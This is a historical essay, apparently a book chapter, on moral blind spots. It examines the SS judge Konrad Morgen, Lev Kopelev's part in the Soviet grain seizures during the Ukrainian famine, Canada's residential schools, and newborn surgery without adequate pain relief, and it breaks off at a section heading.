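Morgen, the judge who met the Auschwitz doctor, spent much of the war looking for wrongdoing. He was a train driver's son from Frankfurt who in 1936 published a dissertation on preventing war. He had joined the Nazi Party and the SS in 1933, by his own account because his mother urged him to. He lost his first post as a judge when he refused to agree to a verdict against a schoolteacher because he thought the court was treating the teacher unfairly for not being a party member. In 1941 he became a judge in the SS's own courts. *Law and Morality under Evil Conditions* (Pauer-Studer, 2012) describes how he pursued corrupt officers in occupied Poland until Himmler demoted him and sent him to the eastern front. Himmler recalled him in 1943 to investigate corruption in the concentration camps.

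At Buchenwald, Morgen found that the former commandant, Karl Otto Koch, had enriched himself from prisoners' property and killed people who knew too much. The Jewish Chronicle's *The only SS judge who brought Nazis to trial* reports that the dead included two hospital workers who had treated Koch for syphilis. Morgen was assigned to investigate corruption, but he also charged Koch with murder. He relied on the old German penal code and on a rule that only Hitler could decide whether an enemy of the state should die. His reports showed sympathy for Koch's victims, and unlike other Nazi judges, he never made contemptuous remarks about Jews.

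He followed a trail of smuggled gold to Auschwitz, probably in the autumn of 1943. He inspected the gas chambers and learned how the SS deceived new arrivals. In 1964 he told a court in Frankfurt that he had felt his first real shock in the guardroom. He had expected spartan simplicity, but found SS men lying on couches, glassy-eyed from drink, while young Jewish women in ordinary clothes served them potato pancakes. He objected most to the guards and the women calling each other *du*, the familiar German word for "you". In the same testimony, he acknowledged that several thousand people had died in the gas chambers the night before his visit.

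The story illustrates rules of moral salience better than any of the diaries. Morgen knew about the gassings and was horrified by them, but the SS code had trained him to react to drunkenness, theft and familiarity with prisoners. When he described the crimes of Oskar Dirlewanger, who commanded a notoriously murderous SS brigade, he likewise complained that Dirlewanger kept a Jewish mistress.

Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* reports that when the SS judge Konrad Morgen discovered the extermination programme, he first thought of fleeing to Switzerland but gave up the idea because he feared the consequences. He also concluded that he could not prosecute the gassings, because Hitler had ordered them and Hitler's orders were law in Nazi Germany. Instead, he pursued the men who ran the camps for killings that nobody had ordered. He arrested Maximilian Grabner, the Auschwitz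 Gestapo chief, for 2,000 such killings. He also sought a warrant for Eichmann, but only for embezzling what History News Network's *Ethics of a Nazi judge* describes as a pouch of diamonds.

Morgen told the Nuremberg tribunal in 1946 that he had also intended to make the government either disown the killers or openly abandon the law against murder. He expected the defendants to plead higher orders, which would oblige the courts to ask the government whether it had ordered the killings. He said he also took his findings to half a dozen senior officials, hoping to reach Himmler and, through him, persuade Hitler to stop the killings.

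His testimony should be read with caution because he was a defence witness for the SS. In the Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript, he insists that the SS had nothing to do with the exterminations and says that prisoners regarded Dachau as a recreation camp. He placed the Auschwitz gas chambers at Monowitz instead of Birkenau, a confusion that Holocaust Controversies' *On the SS judge Konrad Morgen's Monowitz confusion* (2023) examines. He also said that the hair of Arthur Nebe, the head of the criminal police, stood on end when he heard the report. But Nebe had commanded a killing unit in the Soviet Union in 1941, so he can hardly have been shocked to learn that Germans were murdering Jews.

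A letter of 13 December 1943 gives Morgen's account some support. In it he asked Himmler to set up a special court for "political crimes" in the camps, a phrase Pauer-Studer reads as code for the killing of Jews. If she is right, Morgen tried to bring those killings before a court soon after seeing Auschwitz, although he was asking permission from Himmler, who was in charge of them.

Himmler stopped new investigations in the camps in April 1944. An SS court in Weimar sentenced Koch to death that year, and the SS shot him a week before American troops reached Buchenwald. The case against Grabner collapsed. Pauer-Studer thinks Himmler allowed Koch's trial only to frighten other commandants out of stealing. Morgen claimed that camp doctors stopped killing sick prisoners for fear of arrest, and that this saved thousands of lives. Some of this may be true, but it depends on his own testimony.

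It is hard to say what else Morgen could have done, apart from leaving. His blind spot was his view of the SS. According to the Jewish Chronicle, he was moved by individual cruelty but not by state persecution, and he never questioned the deportations. *Criminal Law In Auschwitz* (Fraser, 2019) gives a partial legal explanation, that the official killing of Jews did not count as murder and so fell outside his remit. Pauer-Studer adds a moral explanation, that the SS code praised honesty, courage and respect for property, which decent people also value, so Morgen could live by it and feel upright without asking what the SS was for. He went on defending its ideals for decades. In April 1947, while in American custody, he asked his interrogator why he was in prison, since he had only "investigated War Crimes like you are doing now".

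## Lev Kopelev and the seizure of grain in the Ukrainian famine

Lev Kopelev, a Soviet writer who spent almost ten years in Stalin's prisons and camps, judged himself more harshly than Morgen did. He was imprisoned for showing compassion to Germans in 1945, but he eventually decided that he deserved his sentence for having helped, at the age of twenty, to take grain from hungry Ukrainian peasants. His memoir appeared in English as *The Education of a True Believer* (Kopelev, 1980). The title of the Russian edition, *И сотворил себе кумира* (Kopelev, 2010), means roughly "And Made Himself an Idol".

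### The grain campaign of 1932–33

Around 1930 Stalin's government forced most Ukrainian peasants into collective farms, partly to secure a steady food supply for the growing industrial cities. It also broke up about 200,000 farms belonging to "kulaks", its word for rich peasants, and deported many of their owners. For 1932 it demanded 356 million poods of grain from Ukraine, or nearly six million tonnes. This was less than it had collected in either of the two previous years, but by the beginning of October Ukraine had delivered only 25.9 per cent of the quota.

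The government responded with force. A law that Stalin himself had written in August allowed people to be shot for stealing from a collective farm. In December the government stopped all trade with villages that had not delivered enough grain, and introduced passports for city residents, which made it harder for peasants to leave the countryside. The famine killed roughly three to five million people in Ukraine in 1932 and 1933. Historians still dispute whether the government starved them deliberately or the famine was an unintended result of collectivisation.

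### What Kopelev thought the grain was for

In December 1932 Kopelev was working on the newspaper of a locomotive factory in Kharkiv. The regional party committee sent him, a colleague called Volodya and two printers to the Myrhorod district, which was behind on its grain quota. They took a hand press that fitted on a sledge. At least every other day they printed a leaflet that gave the latest delivery figures, praised villagers who had handed over grain and denounced those who had not. Kopelev also made speeches, often several a day.

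Kopelev told the villagers that factory workers were doing double and triple shifts and that their wives could not find bread. He said Germany, Poland and Japan were preparing to attack, so the factories could not wait. He later insisted he had said only what he believed. He saw most peasants as too ignorant to understand the great truth of communism, not as enemies, and thought he was fighting for their souls as well as their wheat. When one woman wept at a meeting, he asked her to think of city mothers who had nothing to feed their children.

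Some of this was true. The cities were short of food, and some peasants did hide grain. In the village of Popovka the head of the council, Bubyr, had an empty pit dug out, felt along its sides and found about 1.6 tonnes of wheat in tunnels leading off it. The mistake was to assume that anyone without grain must have hidden it well. In Petrivtsi the council head, Vashchenko, questioned farmers at meetings that could last two or three days without a break. He estimated what Stepan Dubyna had harvested, subtracted what nine people should have eaten, and demanded to know where the rest was. Dubyna said his children were already living on sunflower cake, the residue left after the oil is pressed out. Vashchenko told him that if he had not hidden the grain he must have sold it, which was also a crime. Even hunger did not count as evidence that a family had nothing left, because Vashchenko had told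 Kopelev that some people let their children swell up rather than open their pits.

### Pity as a temptation

When persuasion failed, the council sent a team to search the farm and take the grain, along with the cow, the horse and the pigs. Some teams left potatoes and peas for the family, while others took all the food as well as the icons and samovar. Kopelev went along several times and helped write the inventory. Women clung to the sacks and screamed that this was the last of the food, and their children screamed with them. One man told the team to take the soup from his stove as well, and offered his patched boots to the proletariat.

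Kopelev found this agonising. Standing and watching was worse than arguing with the peasants, because while he was persuading them he was also persuading himself. He told himself that he was doing his revolutionary duty and carrying out a historical necessity, so he must not give in to "debilitating pity". He acted on his pity only by making sure that nobody was needlessly rough and that the inventory was accurate.

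Kopelev weighed the villagers' hunger against the eternal peace and earthly paradise that the party promised all mankind. Compared with that, the hunger of even a hundred villages seemed small, so no suffering he could witness would have changed his conclusion. But his reasoning also assumed that taking this grain would bring paradise closer and that nothing gentler would work. These were claims about farming and economics, which he knew very little about, and he accepted them on the party's authority.

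Kopelev felt sick at taking the peasants' grain, but he had learned to treat the feeling as a defect in himself, much as Himmler taught his officers to admire hardness. He later recalled that he had been proud of taking the grain and ashamed of his compassion for the peasants. He therefore tried to overcome the feeling most likely to make him wonder whether he should stop.

Kopelev is a better example than Himmler of a bad morality overriding sympathy, because he seems to have pitied the peasants throughout. His principles were less plainly bad than Himmler's, since he wanted everyone to be fed, including, eventually, the people he was robbing. His moral error was to think he could sacrifice some people without limit for the sake of others, and because of his factual errors he didn't see how little those others would gain.

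Kopelev drew more support from people he admired than from newspapers. One of them, Bubyr, had tuberculosis and a fist-sized hole in one lung. The party had offered him three months in a Crimean sanatorium, but he refused to go until the grain was in. If he was willing to die for the cause, it must have seemed reasonable to ask other people for a few sacks of wheat. But unlike Bubyr, the children whose food he took had not chosen to risk their lives.

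During one search Bubyr grabbed a young woman by the throat because she was hiding something in her mouth. Kopelev, who thought she was a spy with a secret report, held her arm while Bubyr forced it out. It was a hospital certificate for an abortion. All of them were uneasy for the rest of that day, and Kopelev still felt ashamed when he wrote about it more than forty years later. He had learned within minutes that the belief that excused this violence was false, but nobody could test so quickly whether seizing grain would lead to paradise.

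### Where his facts came from

Kopelev compared the party to a church and said that its statistics had held an almost magical power over him. The numbers 518 and 1,040, for new factories and tractor stations, covered walls and rooftops, and he still knew them by heart decades later. He felt personal joy when the Stalingrad tractor factory began to make 120 tractors a day. The grain figures affected him in the same way. Ukraine's deliveries rose from 300 million poods in 1929 to 464 million in 1930, which seemed to prove that collective farming worked. But these figures covered only the grain the state had taken. A higher total could mean that the harvest had grown or that the peasants had been left with less, and nobody could tell which without knowing how much grain they still had.

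Campaign language discouraged people from asking questions. Officials called almost everything a struggle, including pupils' efforts to overcome laziness and caretakers' work to keep pavements clean. In the struggle for grain, they described the villages as a front and a peasant who kept some back as helping the enemy. They called taking a family's last food "indisputable seizure". By the spring of 1933, one village chairman was reporting deaths to the district as "form D".

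Kopelev noticed some abuses, but he could explain them without losing his trust in the party. In January the regional party secretary, Terekhov, came to Popovka and ordered officials to take seed grain from two collective farms, although their members had already met four extra targets. The district newspaper announced a victory. Kopelev refused to print the news and quarrelled with Volodya, who said that the party could not be wrong while the two of them and Bubyr were right. But Kopelev's best argument came from Stalin himself, who had published articles in 1930 blaming local officials for going too far. Kopelev thought Terekhov was doing the same. When the party dismissed Terekhov soon afterwards, Kopelev took it as a sign that the leaders corrected their mistakes.

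People could also plausibly blame local officials for the famine, because some villages starved while others ten or twenty kilometres away got by. Kopelev used a more general excuse during the Second World War, when he noticed that German war reports were often more accurate than Soviet ones. He decided that the Nazis were using small truths to spread a great lie, while his own side sometimes had to lie for the sake of a great truth. This reasoning allowed him to accept any fact without losing his faith.

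### People who saw it differently

Kopelev fell ill after returning to Kharkiv, where lorries were collecting corpses from the streets every night. Once he recovered, he made short trips to the villages. In one village he saw men with sledges going from house to house to ask whether anyone had died. A woman told them that her father had died in the night and that she was too weak to carry him out. In May women died in the fields while weeding. Kopelev knew all this at the time but still blamed the disaster mainly on stubborn peasants, enemy plots and inexperienced local officials.

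Unlike Newton, Kopelev heard the objection from someone close to him. His father, an agronomist who had just toured the starving districts, accused him over dinner of helping to take the farmers' bread. He said scientists experimented on frogs and dogs, but these scientific socialists were experimenting on a whole people. He predicted that peasants would never work on a collective farm as they had on their own land. If he was right, the seizures would not even produce the plenty that was supposed to justify them.

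Another guest, an agronomist and party member named Kondrat Petrovich, had just lost his cousin's whole family to the famine, except for one son. He still defended the party, arguing that it was now correcting its mistakes. Kopelev had always dismissed his father's opinions as the prejudices of a man who had once sympathised with a rival socialist party. This time he dimly sensed some truth in them and felt guilty and helpless. But he said nothing, and was relieved when the argument ended in drunken tears. This reaction is closer to wilful ignorance than anything he had felt in December.

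When Ilya Frid, a colleague whom Kopelev admired as a model Bolshevik, came back from the villages, he could talk only about the famine. He searched the streets and stations for starving peasant children, took them home and spent his whole ration feeding them until he could find them places in orphanages. Evidently a communist could act on his pity without thinking it a weakness, though Kopelev does not say that Frid opposed the seizures. The secret police arrested Frid in 1935 as a follower of Stalin's exiled rival Trotsky, and he died in a camp.

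### East Prussia, 1945

Kopelev spent the Second World War as a propaganda officer, training German prisoners to work against Hitler. When the Red Army entered East Prussia in January 1945, he objected to its soldiers' violence against German civilians, especially the mass rape of women. In his account, reprinted by Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, a general named Okorokov then told him that he was too kind and had a weak "Party backbone", and that "To pity the enemy is to betray your own." Kopelev had once said much the same to himself. Now he answered that he hated fascists as a communist, so his hatred could not lead to rape or pillage.

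He probably saw this wrong so much sooner because his principles now supported his pity. Neither communism as he understood it nor any five-year plan required soldiers to rape. He told Okorokov that he was less concerned for the Germans than for "our morality, our discipline, our glory". He could therefore condemn the soldiers and remain a good communist, whereas condemning the grain seizures would have meant giving up his faith in the party. In East Prussia he was also judging other people's actions rather than his own.

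Ordinary self-interest does not explain the difference. He lost almost ten years of freedom for his protest, while a private doubt in 1933 would not have sent him to prison. He seems to have found it easier to risk prison than to lose the belief that gave his life purpose. Perhaps it also helped that he was in his early thirties by the time he protested and had got to know individual Germans. But he had known peasants too, having spent part of his childhood in a village.

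### Forty years later

Kopelev kept his faith through prison. He was released in 1954 and rejoined the party after the authorities cleared his name in 1956. After Stalin's successors began to expose his crimes, Kopelev took several more years to give up the way of thinking that had made him trust Stalin. The party expelled him in 1968 for signing letters in defence of dissidents. By then he was writing his memoirs, and revising the drafts and reading them to friends raised new questions. He went to the Lenin Library in Moscow to check his memory against the newspapers and decrees of 1932 and 1933.

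Kopelev had particularly fond memories of Pavel Postyshev, who replaced Terekhov in January 1933. For forty years he had considered a letter Postyshev sent to local officials that March brave and honest, because in it Postyshev admitted that people were starving. Stalin had recently told a congress that the peasants' hardships were not worth discussing seriously, so Postyshev seemed frank by comparison. When Kopelev reread the letter, he found that Postyshev had written only of "individual households" going hungry. Postyshev had told officials to stop whining for help and to give what food they could find first to team leaders and the best workers. He had also offered a share of any hidden grain to people who helped find it.

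Kopelev had always remembered the famine and talked about it. He used the library to test the explanations that had shielded the party from blame. Reading the decrees in order, he saw that the government had promised peasants free trade in May and threatened them with camps in August, a contradiction he had never felt before. He also came to distinguish sincerity from morality. He wrote that a fanatic can be sincere if his actions match his convictions, but that a moral person keeps checking those convictions against their consequences.

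Readers should treat the memoir with some caution. Kopelev finished the famine chapter in 1975 and reconstructed long conversations from memory. He also had a motive to stress his sincerity, because belief is a more respectable reason for robbing peasants than fear or ambition. His account of refusing to print Terekhov's victory flatters him and seems to rest on his word alone. But he also confessed to things that nobody else was likely to reveal, and he gave up a cherished memory when the evidence went against it. Yad Vashem's biography describes him only as witnessing the seizures as a journalist, so his own account is more incriminating. Police files from 1935 confirm that he worked with Frid, but no comparable source confirms that he felt pity in the winter of 1932.

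Other insiders told similar stories. Victor Kravchenko, an engineer who had joined the party in 1929, was shocked by the famine. Spartacus Educational's *Victor Kravchenko* quotes his description of people dying "without the excuse of sacrifice for a cause". Yet he served the Soviet state for another decade. His memoir, *I Chose Freedom* (Kravchenko, 1947), opens with his flight from his post in Washington in 1944, and Time quotes him as calling this "expiation for horrors" about which he felt guilty. He was writing for Western readers after breaking with the regime, so he had reason to emphasise his early horror, as Kopelev had reason to emphasise his faith. Dmytro Goichenko, another young communist who took part, admitted in *Красный апокалипсис* ("Red Apocalypse") that he had suppressed the voice of conscience.

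All three men later regretted the cause they had served, and people who never regretted it had less reason to write a confession. In *Lev Kopelev*, the historian Chris Corin treats Kopelev as a guide to the minds of Stalin's "true believers" but also calls him unusual. Kopelev thought he was lucky to have gone to prison, because otherwise, he wrote, he would inevitably have taken part in further crimes.

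## Canada's residential schools and harm done as a kindness

Many of the staff in Canada's residential schools believed they were helping the children they harmed, whereas Lev Kopelev took grain from peasants mainly for the benefit of other people. For more than a century, these boarding schools took Indigenous children from their families to give them a Christian upbringing and a European education, and to stop them living as Indigenous people.

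The Mohawk Institute in what is now Ontario began taking boarders in 1834. Churches ran a small number of residential schools before 1883, when the federal government started to found large ones in the west. The government provided most of the money, and Catholic and Protestant missionaries ran the schools until 1969. The last ones closed in the late 1990s. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children attended them. From 1920 the government could force any First Nations child to attend, and in 1944–45 about 31 per cent of school-age Indigenous children were in residential schools.

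The commission found records of 3,201 deaths between 1867 and 2000, about three quarters of them before 1940. Tuberculosis caused just under half of the deaths with a known cause. In the early 1940s, students died at nearly five times the rate of other school-age Canadian children. The real total is probably higher, because some deaths appear only in church records and the government destroyed 200,000 Indian Affairs files between 1936 and 1944.

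### What officials and staff thought they were giving

In 1883 the prime minister, John A. Macdonald, told the House of Commons that a child who went to school on a reserve remained "simply a savage who can read and write". He wanted to remove children from their parents' influence as far as possible. Mrs J. McDougall, who wrote a history of an early mission orphanage in Alberta, described its work as "blessing the body, culturing the mind and trying to raise spiritual vision". In 1953 a principal in Kenora, Ontario, still thought that "eventual assimilation into the white race" was the Indians' only hope. Lorraine Arbez, who worked at the Qu'Appelle school in Saskatchewan in the 1950s, later said, "my aim was to do something good with them".

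Some of these people gave up a great deal. Emma Crosby, who helped found a girls' home at Port Simpson in British Columbia, buried four of her own children there. At least twelve principals died in office. In 1960 the nuns at the Christie school were earning $50 a month, which made their principal feel "like a heel". These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but they probably also made the work harder to question, much as Bubyr, the dying official, had impressed Kopelev with his devotion to the grain campaign.

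### Thrift, contempt and concealment

The children's hunger had more to do with saving money than with benevolence. Officials hoped that the children's labour and the missionaries' low pay would make the schools almost free to run. In 1937 the government spent $180 a year on each student, while the Manitoba School for the Deaf spent $642. An inspector found in 1925 that the school at Elkhorn, Manitoba, was making about thirty pounds of butter a week and skimming much of the children's milk. The missionaries' generosity made this thrift easier, because they worked for almost nothing and so kept open schools that the government would not fund properly.

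The government also had aims that did not require caring about the children. It wanted to end its treaty obligations and gain control of Indigenous land. Duncan Campbell Scott, the deputy minister who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, said in 1920 that his object was to continue until there was "not a single Indian in Canada that has not been absorbed". Another official observed that tribes were unlikely to cause serious trouble while the government had their children.

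Contempt was often mixed with kindness. R. Baudin, a principal in Ontario, wrote in 1883 that his pupils might be good and moral but "lack great mental capacity". Someone who thinks this of his pupils can sincerely want to help them, but will probably expect little of them and blame them when the teaching fails.

Sexual abuse was different, because officials concealed it. When new accusations emerged in 1891 against Jean L'Heureux, who recruited boys for Catholic schools in Alberta, the department let him resign, and the deputy minister hoped nobody would have to state the reason. In 1939, police in British Columbia refused to return runaway boys to the Kuper Island school because they believed staff were sexually abusing them. The local Indian Affairs official advised the suspects to leave the province, so they escaped prosecution. People who conceal abuse know that others would condemn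 it, and nothing suggests that these officials thought it was good for the boys. By January 2015, the body that compensated victims had received 37,951 claims for injuries from physical and sexual abuse.

Beatings are harder to classify, since many schools of the time used corporal punishment. But in 1895 an Indian agent, D. L. Clink, found a boy at the Red Deer school with bruises where a teacher had hit him with a stick. Clink took the boy away and applied a standard his colleagues already accepted for white children, writing that such conduct "would not be tolerated in a white school for a single day".

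### Peter Bryce's warning

Peter Bryce, the chief medical officer of Indian Affairs, inspected thirty-five schools on the prairies in the spring of 1907. His *Report on the Indian schools of Manitoba and the North-West Territories* (Bryce, 1907) described dormitories where double windows were left in place for at least seven months of the year to save fuel. Children spent ten hours a night in air that became polluted within fifteen minutes, sometimes beside others with tuberculosis. Because schools received a grant for each pupil and had trouble filling their places, they had admitted children who were already ill. Bryce found that teachers and even doctors were at times "inclined to question or minimize the dangers of infection".

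He also left each principal a list of questions about the health of past and present pupils. Fifteen schools replied in time for the report. They had been open for an average of fourteen years, and of the 1,537 pupils they reported on, 24 per cent were dead and 7 per cent were sick. The school at File Hills in Saskatchewan sent the most complete answer. Of its thirty-one former pupils, nine were in good health. Bryce put the deaths at 69 per cent, or twenty-one pupils, although his own description of the cases adds up to twenty-two. Wherever the school knew the cause of death, it was tuberculosis.

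The true death rate may have been higher than these figures, because fewer than half the schools replied and several had lost track of former pupils. Bryce also gave no figures for children who had stayed at home, where tuberculosis was common too. In 1909 he and another doctor examined 243 children at eight Alberta schools and concluded that most infections began at home. So his numbers can't show how many deaths the schools caused, but they were more than enough to show that sick children should not be sleeping in closed rooms with healthy ones.

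Bryce saw that the dormitories were harming children's lungs, but he did not oppose the schools or object to taking children from their parents. He praised the missionaries' "heroic devotion" and recommended more boarding schools, near the reserves and under full government control.

The public soon heard about his findings. The *Ottawa Citizen* quoted them on its front page on 15 November 1907 (Fonseca, 2007, *Canadian Residential Schools*), and the report received wide publicity, according to a backgrounder from the First Nations education body FNESC (2015).

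The government responded, but inadequately. Some officials and Protestant leaders wanted to replace the schools with day schools, but the minister, Frank Oliver, would not act unless all the churches agreed, and the Catholics did not. In 1909 Bryce proposed turning the schools into sanatoria under his own control, which the government thought too expensive. Instead, in 1910 it signed a contract with the churches that raised the grants, set standards for diet and ventilation, and required a doctor to find new pupils healthy before they were admitted, "where practicable". Conditions improved for a while, but inflation reduced the value of the grants, and the government cut them repeatedly in the 1930s. The principal at Red Deer called conditions for the sick there "nothing less than criminal" after influenza killed four children in 1918.

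In *The story of a national crime*, Bryce (1922) put most of the blame on Scott. By his account, Scott had promised action in 1910 in order to stop the National Tuberculosis Association from discussing the findings at its annual meeting. In 1914, a year after becoming deputy minister, Scott told Bryce that he did not need to prepare another medical report and thanked him "cordially" for offering. When Bryce asked in 1918 for statistics on deaths, the department replied that its reports had never noted the causes and that it had no information. Bryce said his oath as a civil servant had prevented him from telling the story until the government retired him in 1921.

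In the pamphlet, Bryce complained at length that the government had passed him over for promotion, and he asked for his job back. He also gave the death rate at File Hills as 75 per cent, without explaining why the figure had been 69 in 1907. But he quoted the department's letters, and the commission's findings agree with his main charge that officials knew about the deaths and did too little. Open History Seminar's *Residential Schools* concludes that the pamphlet embarrassed the government but did not significantly change the schools.

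The officials who read Bryce's reports knew about the deaths, so they did not simply have a blind spot. Some accepted the high mortality by describing it as necessary for Indigenous people to become civilised. The department's failure to collect information on causes of death looks like wilful ignorance, though thrift and inertia could also have caused it.

### What parents and children said

Parents had been complaining about the deaths before Bryce was appointed. Kah-pah-pah-mah-am-wa-ko-we-ko-chin (also known as Tom), a headman of the White Bear Reserve, lost his position in 1897 because he spoke out against residential schools. He wanted a school on the reserve, and pointed out that "many of the children sent from this Reserve to the Schools have died".

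Others complained about the food, the beatings and the teaching. Chief Napahkesit of Pine Creek, Manitoba, said in 1917 that children knew less when they left the school than when they entered it. In 1922, after a student died at Kitamaat in British Columbia, parents kept their children at home until the principal agreed to sign a promise to feed and clothe them properly. Kenneth Thompson, a seventeen-year-old runaway, told police that he did no studying at all, and that if he had to work he might as well work for his father. The authorities sent him back to the school. At least thirty-three children died after running away, usually of exposure.

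Much of this was easy to check, and the government's own inspectors sometimes confirmed it. In 1947 the head of its Nutrition Division concluded that "no school was doing a good feeding job". Between 1940 and 1960, about 41 per cent of first-grade pupils failed to move up each year. Most parents wanted their children educated and often asked for day schools, but a senior Catholic missionary was still objecting in 1958 that day schools would let the children go home to their families every evening.

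Officials generally treated the parents as backward and suspected them of encouraging disobedience. The commission says that once officials saw parents as the enemy, they could dismiss even valid criticism. In 1932 the journal of the Blue Quills school in Alberta called parents who had been ordered to return their children "the savages". J. P. Mackey, who ran the Shubenacadie school in Nova Scotia, thought Indigenous people were natural liars, which gave him a reason to disbelieve any complaint.

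The law encouraged the same reasoning. Under regulations of 1894, an agent could send a child to a residential school if he thought the parent was "unfit or unwilling" to provide for the child's education. A mother who kept her son at home because children were dying at the school might give the agent grounds to take the boy.

### Why kindness is hard to correct

People who believe they are helping need to explain why the people they help object. John Newton had no need to explain why his captives wanted to escape, because he never claimed that the voyage to Antigua was good for them. A convenient explanation for helpers is that the objectors don't yet understand what is good for them, which is why they need help. The helpers can then take resistance as a sign that more help is needed, just as they take cooperation as a sign that the help is working.

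In 1957, Albert Southard, principal of the Gordon's school in Saskatchewan, wanted his pupils to learn to think like white people. He said the school could never have a student council because, as far as the Indian understood the department's policy, "he is against it". Southard was right that Indigenous people opposed the policy, but he treated their opposition as a reason not to ask for their views.

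Sometimes a benefactor is right to overrule an objection. In Jonathan Bennett's example, a mother hands her sick child to a doctor even though the child screams. Her confidence is reasonable partly because she can see later whether the child gets better. The schools could also measure their success, for example by how many pupils survived and how many learned to read, but staff often blamed bad results on the children's supposed nature. Some also valued religious training above all else. T. Ferrier, a principal in Manitoba, wrote in 1903 that building character mattered more than education because of "the evil tendencies of the Indian nature". If the promised benefit is salvation, no result in this life can show that the treatment has failed. Someone who overrules the people they are trying to help should therefore be able to say what result would make them stop.

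A reputation for kindness can also protect abusers. Some parents did not believe their children who told them about sexual abuse, especially in Christian families that could not imagine men and women of God doing such things.

Kindness helped some staff see particular wrongs. Two employees at Prince Albert, Saskatchewan, resigned in 1952 and complained about harsh discipline, and Helen Clafton, a former dormitory supervisor, protested in 1957 about the use of the strap at Lytton, British Columbia. They could make these complaints and still believe that the schools were there to help. It was much harder for staff to conclude that the children would have been better off at home.

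### From testimony to apology

The system began to shrink before Canada admitted that the schools were wrong. After 1945 officials decided that boarding was too expensive and began moving students to day schools and public schools. In 1970 parents occupied the Blue Quills school for seventeen days, until the government agreed to transfer it to an Indigenous education council.

Former students then brought what had happened in the schools to national attention. Nora Bernard began interviewing other survivors of the Shubenacadie school in her Nova Scotia kitchen in 1987, and in 1990 the Manitoba leader Phil Fontaine spoke publicly about the abuse he and his schoolmates had suffered. Between 1991 and 1998 the main churches involved apologised for their part in the schools. By 2005 former students had filed an estimated 18,000 lawsuits. An Ontario court allowed a class action to go ahead in 2004,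 and within months the federal government agreed to negotiate.

The 2006 settlement gave former students $10,000 for their first year at a school and $3,000 for each further year, with separate compensation for abuse. It also created the commission. In June 2008 the prime minister, Stephen Harper, apologised on behalf of Canada and acknowledged that the main purpose of the schools was to remove children from their families and assimilate them.

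The government had known about Bryce's figures for almost a century, but it negotiated only when it faced an expensive defeat in court. This supports Elizabeth Anderson's view that powerful people rarely listen to those they have wronged until they have to. The courts, however, would compensate people for assaults but not for the loss of their language and culture, although destroying these had been official policy. The commission called that policy "cultural genocide" in its 2015 report.

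The Truth and Reconciliation Commission had spent six years travelling across Canada to hear from former students. On 2 June 2015 it released its Calls to Action. The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation now preserves the history of the schools, and its *Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada* (2025) describes the calls as an appeal to governments, organisations and individuals to redress the schools' legacy. On 30 September 2026 the country marked a day of remembrance for survivors and for the children who never came home (CP24, *Canadians mark sixth annual National Day for Truth and Reconciliation*, 2026). Recognising a wrong does not guarantee that it will be repaired. When the commission finished its work, the government had still not carried out most of the recommendations that an earlier royal commission had made in 1996.

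### How much the staff's intentions should count

Some former staff and their children feel that discussion of the schools leaves out the good intentions of the people who worked there and the good they did. The commission partly agrees, saying that most staff were not responsible for the policy of separating families and that many spent much of their time trying to make a harsh system more humane. But it holds that even a sincere belief in bringing Christianity and civilisation could not justify what Canada did.

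These positions are compatible. Good intentions may reduce the blame that a cook or a young teacher deserves, but they don't make it right to take a child from loving parents. Good intentions also excuse some people more than others. Noreen Fischbuch, who taught at schools in Ontario and Alberta in the 1950s and 1960s, remembered seeing it as ordinary teaching: "The kids were getting an education; I had a job." She had far less power than Scott, who had both the death figures and the authority to act on them. But even junior staff could hear children crying at night, and at many schools they ate much better food than the children did. Many of the later staff described their motives years afterwards, when they had reason to remember them kindly.

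Some of the staff who best understood what the children needed were former students. Mary Chapman, who later cooked at Kuper Island, persuaded the school to serve staff and students the same meals. Vitaline Elsie Jenner screamed in Cree for her mother not to leave her when a nun took her into the Fort Chipewyan school in Alberta. She later worked as a girls' supervisor at a residence in the Northwest Territories, where a colleague asked her what games would make the children feel at home. Jenner answered that they probably all wanted a hug, because they were away from their parents.

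## Surgery on newborn babies without adequate pain relief

Into the 1980s, doctors in Britain and the United States often operated on newborn babies after giving them a drug that paralysed them and little or nothing for the pain. Like the officials who ran Canada's residential schools, these doctors had evidence of harm. But doctors' organisations changed their position within a few years, once researchers had measured how surgery affected the babies.

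The paralysing drugs, which are related to the arrow poison curare, stop a patient from moving or crying but do not dull sensation. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a 1980s report on babies who had surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally shuts soon after birth. Of these babies, 77 per cent received a paralysing drug alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic.

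People who worked with newborns disagreed about how common the practice had been. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 that until four or five years earlier, almost all premature babies had undergone surgery with no anaesthetic at all. The assistant director of a Californian infant care unit called this "totally baseless" in a letter to the paper, *Search for Relief From Pain* (1991). Hospitals differed, and some had used anaesthesia on infants for twenty years. A doctor who counted nitrous oxide as an anaesthetic could also honestly deny the newspaper's claim about babies who had received nothing stronger.

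### The reasons doctors gave

According to *History and Overview of Neonatal Pain*, Charles Darwin had written in 1872 that newborns' reactions to painful things were only reflexes. Newborns' nerves also have less myelin, the fatty sheath that speeds up signals in many nerve fibres, and some doctors inferred that their nervous systems were too immature for them to feel pain. Others said that babies would not remember an operation, or that they had probably evolved a high pain threshold to protect them during birth.

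Doctors also feared that the drugs would kill their patients, and they had better grounds for this. Gizmodo reports that when physicians began to anaesthetise infants in the 1940s and 1950s, many suffered cardiac arrest or brain damage. *Fetal Pain*, a recent medical review, says that many clinicians in the 1980s cited the risks of opiates rather than evidence that babies felt nothing. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* describes a survey of British and Irish paediatric anaesthetists from the late 1980s, in which only 13 per cent thought that newborns felt no pain. The share may have been higher a few years earlier, before the research described below became known.

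A doctor who believes a baby will suffer, but that the only drug that could help would probably kill it, faces a terrible choice but has no moral blind spot. However, the fear of killing babies with these drugs seems to have encouraged the belief that babies felt little. According to Gizmodo, surgeons discouraged by the early deaths started to wonder whether infants needed anaesthesia at all. Anyone who decided they didn't had less reason to look for safer drugs. In 1981, Robinson and Gregory showed that premature babies could safely have surgery under fentanyl, a strong opioid. A year later, an expert was still teaching that oxygen and a paralysing drug were enough for closing the ductus.

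### What the early experiments measured

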